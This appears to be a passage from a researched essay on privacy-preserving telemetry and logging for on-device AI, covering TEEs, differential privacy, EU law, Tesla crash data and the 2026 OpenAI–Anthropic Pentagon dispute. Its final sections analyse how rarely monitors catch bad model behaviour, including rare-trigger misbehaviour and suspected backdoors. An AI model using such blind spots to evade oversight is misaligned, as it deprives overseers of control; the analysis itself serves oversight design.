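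Google acknowledges that an operator who can't read a TEE's memory may still learn something through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data, how long a program takes and which parts of memory it uses. Gascón and Raykova cite two published attacks on TEEs, SNPeek and TDXray, and expect researchers to find more.

The system also assumes that the chip maker is independent of Google and doesn't collude with it. Recorder's TEEs run on AMD processors, and a dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake TEE that passes attestation while its operator reads everything inside. Apple takes a stricter approach for its Private Cloud Compute servers in Google's data centres. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), any component that someone could exploit to leak user data has to rely on at least two roots of trust from independent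 vendors, so compromising one vendor isn't enough.

Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. The key service destroys each key when it expires, which makes the data unreadable, but it relies on a clock that Google controls. Phones won't upload if the clock is far off, so Google has a reason to keep it accurate as long as it wants new uploads. Even a slow clock wouldn't let anyone read the transcripts, because the key service would still release keys only to the approved programs.

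The system is also limited in scale. Tandon reports that it runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. Larger language models would need graphics chips or TPUs (Google's AI chips) with similar protection. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, from November 2026, reports that Google has introduced a TPU system for confidential AI, which may help.

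Phones can check the server, but the key service doesn't stop someone from uploading invented transcripts. The noise still protects Anna even if every other upload is fake, but the published statistics would be wrong. Google also plans to offer a simple minimum count, known as k-anonymity. With a minimum of 50, an operator could add 49 fake reports to Anna's real one and see whether her topic appears. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend k-anonymity only where people trust the operator.

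### One message per phone for Android SafetyCore

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), an early description of Google's approach, allowed for cryptography to be added as a defence in case a trusted execution environment (TEE) fails. Gascón and Raykova announced a design that adds it in May 2026. In this design, even the program in the TEE never sees an individual report, and each phone has to send only one message.

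In a simplified example, three phones hide the values 1, 0 and 1 by adding random keys of 412, 87 and 655. They send 413, 87 and 656, which add up to 1,156. Each phone also sends its key in encrypted form. The server can add up the encrypted keys without reading them, and a small committee of other phones helps it decrypt only their total, 1,154. Subtracting this from 1,156 gives 2, the sum of the original values. The actual design uses lattice-based encryption, and the server receives the sum with differential privacy noise added.

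Most phones can go offline as soon as they have sent their message. Committee members do more, but each phone serves on the committee only occasionally. No member can unlock the data alone, so the protection depends on enough of them being honest. The TEE adds a second layer of protection by proving to phones that the server runs the published code.

Gascón and Raykova also worked on *Willow*, a protocol with the same basic structure, introduced by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024). According to the abstract for a competing protocol, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Willow doesn't prevent a server from manipulating the encrypted messages. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Willow relies on an additional committee to verify the sum. If the new design is also open to manipulation by the server, running the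 published code in a TEE should prevent tampering, but the two layers would be less independent than they appear.

Google intends this design for Android SafetyCore, a system service that helps protect people from unwanted content by processing it on their phones. Its developers want to know which threats it catches and where it needs improvement. It isn't clear whether SafetyCore already uses the design. Gascón and Raykova write both that "we're using" it with the SafetyCore team and that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. As of 5 October 2026, no later post in Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* list had a title announcing a launch. Google was probably testing or introducing the design in May, and does not appear to have publicly confirmed full use since.

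Gascón and Raykova also write that engineers will be able to measure the "true positive" rate of safety models without seeing any content. This measurement still requires the phones to have ground truth about the content they flagged, which aggregation can't supply.

Google's October 2026 announcement concerns training models, so it doesn't settle the question. Google Research's post of 2 October, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, introduces a new system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) detail in a paper of the same title. Phones running Gboard used to compute changes to the model and upload those changes, protected by secure aggregation and noise. Now they upload encrypted training data, and TEEs do the training. Daly and colleagues report faster training, better accuracy and stronger privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

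The new access policy contains the complete Python program that will process the data, and this program can evaluate a model as well as train one. Evaluation could be useful for monitoring a keyboard, because the next word someone types shows whether the prediction was right. But the October system uploads the raw data and relies on TEEs to protect it, while the May design protects individual reports even if a TEE fails. Google evidently accepts more dependence on hardware in return for more flexible computation.

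Daly and colleagues also show that a routine restart after a crash could weaken privacy. Suppose a program releases a noisy model every ten rounds of training and crashes during round 206. It may restart from round 200 or later, but not from round 195, because it would then release the round 200 model again with fresh noise. Anyone with both versions could average them to remove some of the noise.

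### How Apple and Meta do it

Apple mainly uses local noise for this purpose. To find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji, it polls phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each poll concerns a fragment of text, and a phone answers either truthfully or at random. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. No server has to handle the true answers, but Apple doesn't give a value for ε in its description, so the strength of the guarantee is hard to compare.

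This doesn't work for long texts, because almost every email is unique. Instead, Apple uses a language model to write many artificial emails and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic and length. Participating phones compare these with a few of the user's recent emails and send a noisy signal about which artificial email is closest. Apple can then test its summaries on the artificial emails that phones choose most often.

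Engineers can read these test cases in full, which they can't do with Recorder's transcripts. But the cases cover common kinds of email, so a bad summary of one person's unusual medical letter will probably go unnoticed.

Meta's PAPAYA system, which Srinivas and colleagues describe, lets analysts choose between local and central noise. An analyst writes a query with one part for phones to run on their own data and another for a server to combine the answers. A phone can reject a query whose privacy settings are too weak. If it accepts, it sends an encrypted histogram to a program in a TEE, which adds the histogram to the total and then discards it. Finally, the program adds noise and removes any bucket with too few people.

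Srinivas and colleagues tested PAPAYA on nearly 100 million Android phones. It had collected about 85% of the data after 16 hours, 90% after a day and 96% after four days. Phones with slower connections were slightly behind at first. The researchers checked the results against true measurements they had stored in a central database for the test. They measured network traffic rather than a model's behaviour.

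| System | What leaves the phone | Where noise enters | What protects the true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Recorder | Encrypted transcript | After counting, in a TEE | The TEE and its published code |
| SafetyCore design | One encrypted report | When the committee unlocks the total | Cryptography and enough honest committee members, with a TEE as a second layer |
| Apple's polling | Noisy answer | On the phone | The phone itself |
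| Meta's PAPAYA | Encrypted histogram | In a TEE or on the phone | A TEE, plus local noise if the analyst chooses it |

### What the statistics leave out

Engineers can't look at individual cases, so if Recorder's histogram shows that 3% of summaries seem wrong, they can't read ten of them to find out why. They can ask further questions, such as whether the speaker had a cold or the recording was noisy, but they have to think of the right explanation before they can ask about it.

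The noise may also hide rare failures. With a million phones and local noise at ε = 1, the estimated number of failures has a standard error of about 960, so a fault on 500 phones would be hard to distinguish from no fault.

Central noise is much less of an obstacle if the operator lists the fault in advance. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 failures, so 20 failures stand out even among 10 million phones. But if nobody listed the fault, its appearance in the results could expose the only person who had it, so the program has to drop labels with low counts. In Tandon's example, the system releases "reminder" and "business meeting" but withholds "alien encounter".

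A simple version of this rule shows how high the threshold T has to be. If each person contributes one label, a label from a single person should appear with a probability of at most δ. At ε = 1, Laplace noise exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−t), so

½e^(−(T − 1)) = δ.

If δ is one in 100 million, T is about 19. A fault that 15 people report would then appear only about 1% of the time. If 1% of phones send the relevant data, a fault on 1,000 phones would produce about ten reports, which the program would almost certainly drop.

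Each new question also uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that the operator allows for one person's data. In the simplest accounting, ten questions at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10. To keep the total at 1, the operator could ask each question at ε = 0.1. Measuring the 1% failure rate as precisely as before would then take about 20,000 phones with central noise, or about 100 million with local noise.

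In an example policy for Google's system, the program may use each upload only once. If someone eats a poisonous mushroom in November, the operator of a similar system may be unable to ask a new question about October's photos, because the earlier analysis used up the budget or the keys expired. PAPAYA is less strict. Its privacy limits apply to each query separately, and Meta tries to ensure that analysts don't ask about the same data repeatedly. The looser limits make investigation easier, but people whose phones answer many queries get a weaker guarantee overall.

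### Whether this is acceptable for safety faults

The best argument for accepting these losses is that many serious faults affect enough devices in a large fleet to be detected. A fault on one phone in 10,000 affects 1,000 phones out of 10 million, more than 50 times the threshold of 19 if they all report it. Noise added centrally would hardly change the count. An operator could also see a failure rate rise from 1% to 2% after an update, identify the affected phone models and try to reproduce the fault in a laboratory. Without privacy protection, people might refuse to share any data.

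SafetyCore handles content that people may find distressing or deeply private, so sending it to an engineer could be worse than missing a few errors. Noisy counts are a sensible choice in this case, especially if they cover known categories.

The case against collecting only private statistics is strongest for severe faults that nobody anticipated. If the mushroom app calls a death cap edible, one report should be enough to start an investigation. Under differential privacy, one report can hardly change the result, and no choice of ε can reveal a single case while keeping it hidden. A language model that sorts failures into known categories may also put a new hazard under "other", where a few cases go unnoticed. A company can also choose questions whose answers it expects to like, though published policies let outsiders see part of what it asks.

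Aggregate statistics are therefore a good way to monitor known faults but shouldn't be the only way to learn about serious ones. The mushroom app could keep the photo, the scores and the software versions on the phone for a week, and let the user send them if something goes wrong. If the noisy counts rise, the app could also invite affected users to share their cases. People who send a full report give up their privacy for that case, and the reports engineers see will depend on who agrees to send them. Someone poisoned by a death cap may be too ill to send a report, so the app should let a relative or a doctor do it.

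## What the law requires to be logged and what it restricts

Letting users decide whether to send a full report is also roughly what European privacy law requires. The ePrivacy Directive limits what companies may read from people's devices, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data they may collect. But the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep records of what some AI systems do. A company whose model runs on its customers' hardware may have to comply with all three.

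### Which systems must keep a log

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as screening job applicants or identifying people from a distance. Others are high-risk because they are a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body has to assess under an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

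The mushroom app probably fits neither description, so the Act would not require its maker to log anything, even though a wrong answer can kill someone. A phone app that checks moles for signs of skin cancer would normally count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the logging rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Under the amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules generally cover a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The maker of a mole app released in July 2028 might therefore never have to add a log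 if later updates are small.

Some safety-critical edge devices fall outside these articles. Cars and aircraft come under the product laws in Section B of Annex I, to which the logging rules don't apply, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery there too. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on logging, retention by the manufacturer and monitoring after sale, but they don't have to reflect the article on retention by the business that uses the machine. A sensor that only helps a factory schedule maintenance may not be high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people.

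### What the log has to contain

The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works after sale. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that a system often remains in use after the contract with the company that stores its logs ends. A log on a device can also last longer than the maker is willing to support it.

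Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

The minimum log the law requires can help investigators find false matches but not missed ones, because the only images it must contain are those that led to a match. For example, a camera that recognises a wanted man the only time he walks past can produce the same log as one that recognises him once and misses him nine times.

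The mole app's maker has to work out what to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each inference and information about it, so that engineers can identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. It also treats drift detection as a way to monitor a system after sale. Daily counters like the wristband's could help detect drift, but they probably wouldn't be enough on their own, because nobody could use them to find the photo the app got wrong.

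*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on people and AI systems working together, argues that even a detailed log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions may be insufficient, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log may show that the mole app raised an alert and a doctor closed it, but not whether she examined the mole first. The practical point is good, but the legal claim is less convincing because Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and explicitly requires a record of who checked the results only for biometric identification.

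### Who has to keep a log that stays on the device

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that sells a system under its own name, even if another firm built it, and the deployer is the business or public body that uses the system. *Article 19* (Future of Life Institute) and *Article 26* (European Commission) give both nearly the same duty. They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

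The Act doesn't define control. A sensible reading is that a company controls a log if it can get at the log, or decide whether to keep it, without needing anyone else's permission. For the mole app, that would mean:

| Where the log is | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's server | Must keep it | Must keep it if it can also manage the stored log |
| On a clinic's tablet that only the clinic can open | No duty to keep it | Clinic must keep it |
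| On a clinic's tablet from which the provider can fetch or delete logs | Probably must keep it | Clinic must keep it |
| On a patient's own phone, which the provider can't access | No duty to keep it | There is no deployer |

The third row is the most debatable because the provider could argue that the clinic, which owns the tablet, controls the log. But a provider that can erase the log remotely also has some control over whether it is kept. It would be odd if the provider could avoid the duty simply by never downloading the file, though a court might disagree.

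In the last row, nobody has to keep the log. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of "deployer". The app must still be able to record events, but the patient may delete the log the next day. If it later turns out that the app missed a melanoma, the evidence may already be gone without anyone having broken the retention rules.

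A clinic can rarely justify deleting logs early to save storage. If the app records 200 bytes for each check and the clinic does 100 checks a day, six months of logs take up less than 4 megabytes. Adding a two-megabyte photo to each entry raises this to about 36 gigabytes, which could fill a tablet. An app that overwrites old entries should therefore let the clinic export them first.

A provider can limit its retention duty by leaving logs on customers' devices, but it still has to find out how its system performs. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the effort must be proportionate to the risks. The mole app's provider could ask clinics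 to compare a sample of the app's results with biopsies, or use private aggregation to collect less data. Article 26 requires clinics to monitor the app and report serious incidents immediately, but patients using it privately have no such duty.

The 2026 amendments didn't postpone Article 72 itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date stayed the same, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice, it covers few systems until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first systems are likely to need them.

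### When telemetry needs consent

The duty to monitor the mole app doesn't entitle its provider to read logs on a patient's phone. The amended AI Act doesn't affect the ePrivacy Directive, and it makes only narrow exceptions to the GDPR, such as for detecting bias.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, also covers other information stored on users' devices. As quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*, it allows a company to store information on a user's "terminal equipment", or access information already stored there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear information. Terminal equipment includes phones, laptops and many other connected devices.

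The directive makes exceptions to consent for access that serves only to transmit a communication, and for access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The second exception lets the mushroom app upload a photo when the user asks for a second opinion from a server. A crash report needs consent because the app can identify mushrooms without sending one, even though the report may help the operator fix a bug. A daily count of uncertain answers also needs consent, even if it reveals nothing about the user, because Article 5(3) protects all information on the device, not only personal data.

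The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets the article broadly. Its statement on the draft guidelines (EDPB, 2023) listed local processing among the techniques they cover, alongside tracking pixels and unique identifiers. Under the guidelines, finalized in October 2024 (EDPB, 2024), a company gains access to information when its software instructs a device to send back a result, even if the device calculated it. The wristband's daily snapshot therefore isn't exempt just because the raw motion data stays on the device.

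Mondaq's *EDPB Reiterates Its Broad Reading of the Cookie Rule* (2023) warns that this broad reading may have unintended consequences. For example, a count protected by differential privacy needs the same consent as a complete location history, so companies have less reason to choose the more private method. The reading is still consistent with the article, which protects the device as well as the data. The EDPB's guidelines don't bind the courts, but a company that ignores them risks a dispute with the regulators who wrote them.

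Neither exception covers telemetry that a company needs to meet its own legal duties. If 70% of patients refuse to share data from the mole app, the provider has to monitor the app using data from the other 30%, clinics and other sources. This can work because Article 72 doesn't require data from every device, although patients who refuse may differ from those who agree.

The Commission has proposed loosening the consent rule. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* describes a separate package of 19 November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and the Data Act, among other laws. The proposal would allow access without consent for a few more purposes, including measuring a service's own audience in aggregate and keeping the service secure. Counting how many people use the mushroom app might qualify, but checking whether it names mushrooms correctly probably wouldn't. The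 AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026 don't include this change.

### How much data the purpose justifies

Even when a user consents to a company reading their device, the GDPR's minimisation rule requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The company must specify that purpose before collecting the data. Studying how car batteries age, for instance, doesn't require the precise location data that Volkswagen's software subsidiary left exposed.

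The test for reports can help a company apply this rule. The company should choose the report with the least personal data among those that can answer its question. A daily count of uncertain answers for each version is enough to show whether a new version of the mushroom app gives them more often. That count can't show whether the app confuses death caps with field mushrooms, so the operator has a good reason to ask for some photos.

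However, the operator can't collect everyone's photos in case they prove useful later, even if some complaints are impossible to investigate without them.

The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data, or make it anonymous, once they no longer need it. It sets no fixed period, so each company has to justify its own. A provider could keep the mole app's results, model versions and times for six months but delete most photos after a week. If it suspects an error, it could justify keeping the photo until the investigation ends.

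### The user's right to data from the device

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products, such as cars and wristbands, a right to the data their use generates. If the user can't get the data directly from the product, the company that holds it must provide it free of charge, at the same quality as its own copy. The user can also have the company send it to someone else, such as an independent repair shop. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must give the user direct access where relevant and technically feasible.

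The right covers only data the manufacturer designed to be retrievable. The wristband's counters would probably qualify, but the intermediate values its model overwrites would not. The Data Act also excludes information that a company infers from the data using complex algorithms. The wearer may therefore get her motion data but not the model's classification of it as running, although she would need both to check whether the model was right.

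### What recorders in cars store

Because the AI Act's logging articles don't apply to cars, vehicle rules largely determine what evidence is available after a crash. All new cars in the EU have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. UN Regulation No. 160 sets out what it records in the few seconds around a crash, including speed, braking, accelerator use, seat belts and airbags. If an airbag deploys, the recorder locks the data so a later event can't overwrite it. The recorder doesn't store video, sound or location, and EU law forbids it to store information that would identify the car or its owner.

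UN Regulation No. 157 requires a second recorder in cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which steers and controls speed without constant supervision. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running.

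Suppose these records show that the system was driving, started an emergency manoeuvre at 14:03:14 and hit a pedestrian one second later. The software may have recognised the pedestrian too late because of a dirty lens, or it may have detected her in time and wrongly predicted that she would stop. Both cases can leave the same entries, so investigators couldn't tell from the records which one happened. They would need the camera images and the software's interpretation of them, which the UN rules don't require either recorder to keep.

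The United States doesn't apply these UN rules. Federal regulations specify what an event data recorder must store if a car has one, but don't require one. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. The US has no general federal law equivalent to the AI Act's logging rules, the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule or the GDPR, although some states, including California, have their own privacy laws. People who sue a company in American courts have broad powers to demand its records, but these powers are effective only if the company finds the records and hands them over.

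### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

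The car recorded video and readings from its internal systems, sent them to Tesla within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, that it didn't have the data. As the Washington Post reported in August 2025, a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car, and Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately.

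The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected an obstacle ahead and failed to warn the driver. Speed and braking data alone couldn't have shown whether the car detected the SUV, because it could have crashed at the same speed without braking either way. Much of the dispute might have been avoided if the car had kept its own copy of the data, as an event data recorder must after an airbag deploys.

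In a similar case, the EU's Data Act would let a driver who owned the car demand the data that Tesla held and have it sent to the victims, but a driver partly to blame for the crash may have little reason to do so. The victims weren't users of the car, so the Act would give them no right of their own to the data, and they would probably still need a court order to get it.

In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* notes that trust in the company came up several times during the trial, but the verdict doesn't show how much the missing data influenced the jurors.

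Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million, based on the amounts above. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, still listed the case as pending in August 2026 (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

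## How far monitoring can check a model's behaviour

The data from George McGee's Tesla helped a jury judge a crash that had already happened. Many people expect monitoring to do more than that, and to keep a model in check while it is still in use. That expectation rests on five premises:

1. When the model does something bad, the device records it.
2. The record reaches the operator.
3. A person or a program recognises that the record shows something bad.
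4. They recognise it in time to prevent harm.
5. Someone can then do something about it.

Suppose a user in the woods photographs a death cap and a mushroom app identifies it as a field mushroom. The phone may store that answer, but only an expert who also had the photo could spot the mistake. The photo reaches the expert only if the user agreed to share it and the phone gets a signal, and the expert then has to pick it out from thousands of others.

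Symptoms of death cap poisoning usually take at least six hours to appear, so a warning the same afternoon might still help her. A warning two days later would probably be too late for her, but the operator could still correct the app before it misled anyone else. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to satisfy for a recurring fault than for a single disaster.

The fifth premise, that someone can act on an anomaly, is easy to overlook. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear what to do after detecting one. Even a good plan may depend on another company to carry it out. For example, an app maker that relies on Apple's built-in model can't restore an old version. It can only change its prompts or switch the feature off.

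### The chance of seeing one bad event

Suppose 30% of devices send reports, the operator checks a random 1% of the exchanges on those devices, and its monitor recognises 80% of the bad ones it checks. Assume too that nobody falsifies the reports. The chance of seeing any particular bad event is

0.30 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

If each bad event has a 0.24% chance of being seen, the chance of seeing at least one of n bad events on n different devices is 1 − 0.9976ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 1,250. A fleet with 100,000 exchanges a day, of which one in 10,000 is bad, takes about four months to produce that many bad events, and by then about 1,250 people have had a bad answer.

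Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change | Chance of seeing one event | Events needed for a 95% chance of seeing any |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | About 1,250 |
| The monitor recognises every bad exchange it checks | 0.30% | About 1,000 |
| 60% of devices report | 0.48% | About 620 |
| The monitor checks every exchange on reporting devices | 24% | 11 |

Even a perfect monitor hardly helps, because it checks only 1% of the exchanges. Checking all of them would be far more effective. A guard model on the phone could do that without uploading the text, but it would use some battery power.

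These figures assume that the events are spread over the fleet. If they all happen on one device, perhaps because its owner has found a way around the model's safeguards, detection depends on whether that device reports, which has a 30% chance. The chance of detecting at least one of n events is then 0.30 × (1 − 0.992ⁿ), since each event on a reporting device has a 99.2% chance of going unnoticed. This chance is about 17% after 100 events and never exceeds 30%. Even if every affected device misbehaves constantly, the problem has to reach nine devices before there is a 95% chance that at least one of them reports.

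### Alerts that are mostly false

When bad exchanges are rare, a monitor that checks every exchange can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose it screens 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are bad, and it detects 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The operator gets 80 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The reviewer also reads exchanges from thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

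The operator can't just count the alerts instead of reading them. Chance alone typically moves the number of false alarms up or down by about 100, so an extra 80 alerts wouldn't stand out.

For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 125,000. Alternatively, a second monitor could check everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 64 real alerts and only ten false ones. The reviewer would have far fewer alerts to check, but the two monitors together would miss 36 of the 100 bad exchanges. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because two monitors trained on similar data are likely to misjudge the same conversations about a crime series.

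Whether one real alert in 126 is good enough depends on the harm. A company might pay for 336 hours of reading to find people planning a poisoning, but would not do so to find rude answers. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of a live system, according to a warning cited by Rao and colleagues.

### What a clean record proves

When a monitor finds no bad events, the operator can still estimate an upper limit on their rate. If each exchange has probability p of containing a bad event, the chance of n clean exchanges in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 30,000 clean exchanges, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of bad events is below about one in 10,000.

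That limit still allows for nearly 1,000 bad events a day in a fleet that handles 10 million exchanges daily. To lower it to one in a million, the operator would need three million clean exchanges.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor recognises every bad exchange it checks and that the exchanges are independent. If the monitor recognises only 80% of bad exchanges, the limit rises to one in 8,000. If the 30,000 exchanges come from 300 people with 100 each, and a speech model fails every time it hears certain accents, the operator has only 300 independent observations. A clean record then shows only that the fault affects less than about 1% of people like those 300. If the operator receives only totals with noise added to protect privacy, a few real failures may not show up.

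A model may also misbehave only in response to some rare input, in which case its record stays clean until someone supplies that input.

### Who shares data, and when it arrives

A larger sample doesn't correct for differences between users who share their data and those who don't. Suppose 30% of users share data and get one bad answer per 10,000 exchanges, while the other 70% get ten. If both groups use the model equally often, the fleet's true rate is 7.3 per 10,000, but the operator measures a rate of one. Collecting more data from the same volunteers would make the operator more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

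There are good reasons to expect shared interactions to differ from unshared ones. Someone who uses an assistant to write scam messages will probably decline to share them. People who share mushroom photos may be enthusiasts who know how to photograph the gills, and so get better answers than beginners. The bias can also make the model look worse than it is, for instance if people start sharing only after a bad answer annoys them.

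Rao and colleagues point out that employees with an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts for some queries, which may well be the ones they least want their employer to read. They also note that privacy law and a company's own promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing activity logs.

Even complete and accurate reports can come too late. For example, a weeding robot working in a valley without reception might mistake young beets for weeds after a faulty update. It sprays them from eight in the morning until four, drives back to the barn and uploads a perfect record of its work at five. The operator recognises the mistake within minutes and withdraws the update, but the crop is already dead. If 50 robots started work with the same update that morning, 50 fields may be lost before the first report arrives.

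### OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about military use

In 2026, two AI companies made different claims about whether they could check how the US military used their models. A dispute began when the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

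OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publicly set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices, and would run its own safety software. It claimed this would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also be involved, and the company could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

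The arrangement makes the first two premises much easier to satisfy, because requests go through software that OpenAI runs. The third is harder to satisfy because the contract prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, and the requests and answers that a classifier checks don't have to show the user's intention. An analyst who asks the model to find links in a table of phone numbers may be tracking a foreign spy or an American protester. If the table doesn't show whose numbers they are, the request looks the same in both cases, so by the test for reports the classifier can't verify that limit.

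OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the weapon itself. A cloud model can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could choose a target from images before launch and leave the flying to other software. The contract forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits.

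Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei runs a rival company that had just lost its place at the Pentagon, so his opinion is no more independent than OpenAI's own claim. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for how many violations the classifiers would miss.

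Anthropic said in an April filing with a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* adds that the filing concerned classified military networks.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ends with supplying the model. The company can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. According to evidence in the case, Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The scores may help the Pentagon supervise its own staff if it reviews them, but they don't help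 Anthropic enforce its usage policy, which is purely a contractual limit.

The two companies' claims describe different arrangements, so both can be true. They support OpenAI's complaint that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. Anthropic's claim has better evidence, since the government had a strong incentive to refute it and didn't.

Anthropic can't observe its model on a classified network because the customer controls the network. A faster connection or a bigger battery would make no difference, since a classified network isn't edge hardware and can have large servers, mains power and plenty of storage for logs. A developer whose model runs on a bank's private servers could be in the same position.

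### The government's fears and the courts' decisions

In a memo of 2 March, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared hidden biases, "backdoors" giving Anthropic secret access, and "drift" as the company introduced new data. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the military.

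The government later backed away from the claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, relying instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Anthropic responded to the point about drift by saying that a deployed model is static and can't degrade on its own. That is true of the weights, but the inputs can still drift, for example if an opponent starts using new vehicles. Only someone inside the network could notice this.

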